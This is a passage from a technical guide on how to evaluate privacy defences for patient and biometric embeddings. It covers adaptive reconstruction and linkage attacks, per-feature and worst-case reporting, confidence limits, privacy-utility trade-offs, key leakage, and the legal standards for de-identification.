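*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences against membership inference and found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage about tenfold. One reason was that those evaluations used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The HAMP defence, for instance, replaces a model's confidence scores with random ones in the same order. This defeats standard attacks, which rely on those scores, but an attacker can use the model's predicted labels instead.

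Evaluators should always test projections against adaptive attacks. At a minimum, they should train every decoder on protected vectors, which PPFT's main attacker did not do. The attack should also directly target the evaluator's measure of success, as the improved attack on PolyProtect did.

A claim of reconstruction resistance should be tested against more than one type of decoder. In *Reconstruction of Privacy-Sensitive Data from Protected Templates*, Rezaeifar, Razeghi and colleagues (2019) tested a defence that applies a random projection, rounds each result to −1, 0 or 1, and hides the zeros among false entries. On artificial data whose values were independent of each other, a simple matrix inverse did about as well as a neural decoder, and the defence performed as the theory predicted. On images of handwritten digits, the matrix inverse produced mostly noise, while the neural decoder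 often produced readable digits because it had learned what digits look like. The artificial data had no such structure to learn.

Rezaeifar and colleagues trained the decoder on codes without the false entries, so a decoder trained on the full defence might have done even better. Their results are a good reason to distrust any test on artificial data. A reasonable set of attacks would include a ridge decoder, a neural decoder, a search that uses a prior and, for linkage, a direct comparison with a list of candidates.

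The defence should also be tested against at least one attack that was not used to design it. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues responded to their own attack by drawing a random key, attacking the result, and drawing another key if the attack succeeded. In the slowest setting, this took nearly 500 failed keys and about half an hour per person. They then tested the chosen keys with the same attack they had used to select them, but from new starting points, and it succeeded on at most 4.4% of templates. A key that resists one attack may still be weak against another, such as a decoder trained on embeddings that the attacker has protected with the same key.

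### Check that the attack can succeed

An attack may fail because of a programming error, too little training data or a poor choice of network, so the evaluator should also run the same attack on unprotected embeddings. If R² is 0.60 without the projection and 0.05 with it, the projection has clearly made a difference. If R² is only 0.08 without the projection, the attack was too weak to test it.

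A second useful check is to test the decoder against a deliberately weak defence, and Wang and colleagues included one. A secret rotation is a good choice because it removes no information. A decoder given many more known pairs than the embedding has dimensions should recover almost as much from rotated embeddings as from the originals. If it recovers much less, the evaluator cannot treat its failure against the real defence as evidence that the defence works.

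The evaluator also needs to know what the attacker could have guessed, so every test should include shuffled vectors and an imputation baseline, the two controls from the previous section.

Finally, the evaluator should increase the number of pairs and the size of the decoder until the results stop improving. If they are still improving when the computing budget runs out, the measured leakage is a lower limit.

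### Report each feature and the worst-off patients

Suppose a hospital tests whether an attacker can recover 100 laboratory values from projected embeddings, and reports an average R² of 0.05. This could mean that the attacker recovers about 5% of the variance in every value, which would reveal little about anyone. But it could also mean that the attacker recovers five values perfectly and learns nothing about the other 95:

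(5 × 1 + 95 × 0) / 100 = 0.05

Negative R² values can make the average even more misleading. R² is negative when a decoder does worse than guessing the mean, which often happens with new patients. If the other 95 values each had an R² of −0.05, the average R² would be 0.0025, and the hospital might conclude that nothing had leaked.

The hospital should report the attack's results for each feature separately. With 100 features, a few will look exposed by chance, so it should repeat the attack on those features with a new group of patients.

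Averages over patients hide the same problem. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a "name and shame" defence, which publishes whether one particular person's data was in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. Over a dataset D with |D| people, any attack's success rate satisfies

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|D|

A defence that always exposes the same person out of 50,000 looks nearly perfect, because the attack beats guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points.

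Real data can behave similarly. Aerni and colleagues studied 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of 50,000 everyday photographs. They set the attack to wrongly flag 0.1% of the photographs that a classifier had not trained on. The attack detected 4% of the training photographs by the usual measure, which pools all the photographs, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time for the single most exposed photograph. The most exposed photographs were mislabelled or showed something odd, such as a boat on land. Their equivalents in hospital data might be the records of patients with rare diseases or extreme test results.

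Training thousands of models is rarely practical, so Aerni and colleagues recommend canaries, which are test examples designed to be as vulnerable as the most exposed real ones. They added 500 mislabelled photographs and came close to the worst-case figure with only 64 models. Averaging over the 500 most exposed real photographs would have given 63%.

Canaries are even easier to use with embeddings, because the evaluator does not have to retrain the encoder. A hospital can invent records for patients with rare combinations of diagnoses, run them through the encoder and projection, and measure how much the attacker recovers. The fake names in the notes that Morris and colleagues attacked served much the same purpose.

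Some patients' data will be easy to guess without any embedding, so the hospital should compare the attacker's results for these patients with the imputation baseline too. It should also check whether the attacker can tell which reconstructions are right, because recovering 1% of records is far more dangerous if the attacker can pick them out.

### Use new patients, and enough of them

The evaluator should divide the data by patient, so that no test patient has records in the data used to train the encoder, the projection or the decoder. A decoder trained on the test patients can recognise them, which makes the attack look too strong. The opposite error is possible if the defender trained the projection on them, because it may then protect them better than it would protect new patients. If the hospital also plans to release vectors for patients who were in the training data, it should report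 their results separately.

The number of patients limits what a failed attack can show. Suppose an attack tries to reconstruct 300 patients' records, one each, and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

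p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So the attack could still work on up to about 1% of patients, or about 500 people if the hospital released embeddings for 50,000. When no attack succeeds, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 patients without a single success.

Several recordings from one patient are not independent trials. If the 300 attempts used 15 heart traces from each of 20 people, and an attack tends to work on all of a person's traces or none, the hospital has in effect tested only 20 cases, and the limit is about 14%.

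These limits apply only to the attacks the evaluator ran. Even many failures by one decoder put no limit on the success rate of a better one. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues acknowledge this when they define their worst-case attacker as the most powerful one discovered so far.

### Measure utility at the same setting

A defence usually has a setting that trades privacy for utility, such as the number of dimensions or the amount of noise. The evaluator must measure privacy and utility at the same value of that setting. The table shows why, using PolyProtect results for one encoder and photographs of people in a car. The attack and the system used the same kind of threshold as before.

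| Numbers kept, from 512 | Keys | Embeddings inverted | Right person rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | Random | 78.3% | 3.3% |
| 103 | Selected | 0.2% | 20.3% |
| 255 | Random | 99.2% | 1.1% |
| 255 | Selected | 0.8% | 8.5% |

Quoting the lowest inversion rate alongside the lowest rejection rate would be misleading, because no system achieves both. When the inversion rate is 0.2%, the system fails to recognise one in five genuine users.

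Tai turns this principle into a rule he calls a privacy-utility gate. The evaluator fixes the lowest acceptable utility and the smallest worthwhile reduction in leakage, and the defence passes only if a single setting meets both.

The defence should also beat a simple alternative. Aerni and colleagues found that researchers often compare a new defence with differentially private training that uses enough noise to ruin the model, which makes the new defence look good. They reduced the noise until the model was about as accurate as those trained with the five defences they tested. The formal guarantee was then meaningless, but the training still protected the most exposed examples better than any of the five. A hospital could make a similar comparison by adding noise to the original embeddings until they predict only as well as the projected ones. If the attacks recover less from the noisy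 embeddings, the hospital has little reason to use the projection.

### Release several vectors, then lose the key

An attacker may collect several vectors for the same person, because patients return to hospital and institutions change their software. *Interpretable security analysis of cancellable biometrics using constrained-optimized similarity-based attack* (2020) states that irreversibility should hold even when someone steals several templates and knows the parameters used to generate them. Biometrics researchers use the term "attack via record multiplicity" for an attempt to combine the templates.

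Suppose a hospital uses a linear projection to reduce the same 512-number embedding to 103 numbers on five occasions, with a new random matrix each time. An attacker who knows one of the matrices has 103 equations and cannot solve for the embedding without a prior. With all five, the attacker has 515 equations, which is generally enough to recover the embedding exactly.

*Cancellable Template Design for Privacy-Preserving EEG Biometric Authentication Systems* (2022) combines random projection with other operations to protect EEG templates. It argues that an attacker with several templates and their keys would still face infinitely many solutions. Given the attack on PolyProtect, such an argument should not replace a test.

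*General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues, 2023) provides a measure of unlinkability. The evaluator compares pairs of protected templates from the same person and pairs from different people, then measures how distinguishable the two sets of similarity scores are. The result runs from 0 (fully unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable). PolyProtect scored between 0.17 and 0.26, which Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues consider good.

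However, they compared the protected templates directly. An attacker who knew the two random keys could first invert both templates, which usually works, and then compare the recovered embeddings. Linkage tests need adaptive attackers as much as reconstruction tests do. Many studies have not tested linkage. The 2021 survey *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* found that, for most methods, researchers had supported unlinkability and renewability only with verbal arguments.

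Unlinkability can also conflict with the purpose of a release. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, want aid organisations to detect people who enrol twice. That is impossible if each enrolment has its own key, so they propose one key for everybody. A hospital that wants to search for similar patients would face the same choice. A shared key makes vectors comparable, but every leaked pair then helps an attacker against all the other patients.

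Finally, the evaluator should assume that the key leaks and report what an attacker could then recover. According to the same survey, homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, gives no protection to face templates once someone has the decryption key, and researchers had not considered this when assessing renewability. A hospital can choose a new key and issue new vectors, but it cannot retrieve the copies an attacker already has. Leaked genetic data is a lasting risk because a patient's DNA stays the same for life, while old laboratory results become less revealing over time. The test of renewability should therefore give the attacker the old vector, the old key and the new vector together.

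### What the law asks

Privacy law is concerned with whether someone can identify a patient, and reconstruction is only one way to do that. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule (45 CFR 164.514) gives hospitals two ways to de-identify health data. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, as long as they do not know that the remaining data could identify someone, or a qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is very small. In the EU, Gadotti and colleagues explain, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines anonymous information as information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, taking into account the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. The EDPB's draft guidelines on applying this test were open for comment until 30 October 2026. That month, the EU's member states agreed their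 position on amending the GDPR. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, by White, reports that they would keep its definition of personal data, though the final text has yet to be negotiated. Under either system, a successful linkage attack is strong evidence against a claim of anonymity, but a failed reconstruction is much weaker evidence for one because the recipient may have other ways to identify the patient. For genetic data, these could include relatives' DNA, as Chatzitheodorou points out in *It's all 'relative'*.

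### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Our attack did not reconstruct the records." | The attack works on unprotected vectors, and the evaluator retrained it on protected ones. |
| "The projection resists reconstruction while its key is secret." | Several kinds of attack fail with no known pairs, a few, and many more than the vector has numbers. |
| "The projection resists reconstruction even if the attacker knows it." | Retrained decoders and searches fail with unlimited pairs, for every protected feature and for canaries. |
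| "The tested attacks succeed on fewer than 1% of patients." | No successes on about 300 independent new patients, or a larger test with a few successes and an upper confidence limit below 1%. |
| "The vectors do not reveal this diagnosis." | Non-linear classifiers trained on protected vectors do no better than an attacker with the same background information and no vector for the patient. |
| "Nobody can link the vectors to named patients." | Matching fails against a list that includes the patients' other records, across several releases and with the keys known. |
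| "The hospital can replace stolen vectors safely." | An attacker with the old vector, the old key and the new vector learns no more than one with the old vector and key. |
| "The projection protects patients without making the data less useful." | Privacy and utility results come from the same setting, and plain noise with equal utility leaks more. |
| "No attacker can do better than this limit." | A mathematical proof whose assumptions hold for the data. Failed attacks cannot establish it. |
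| "The data are anonymous" or "de-identified." | A legal assessment of who will receive the data and how they could identify patients, with attack results as part of the evidence. |
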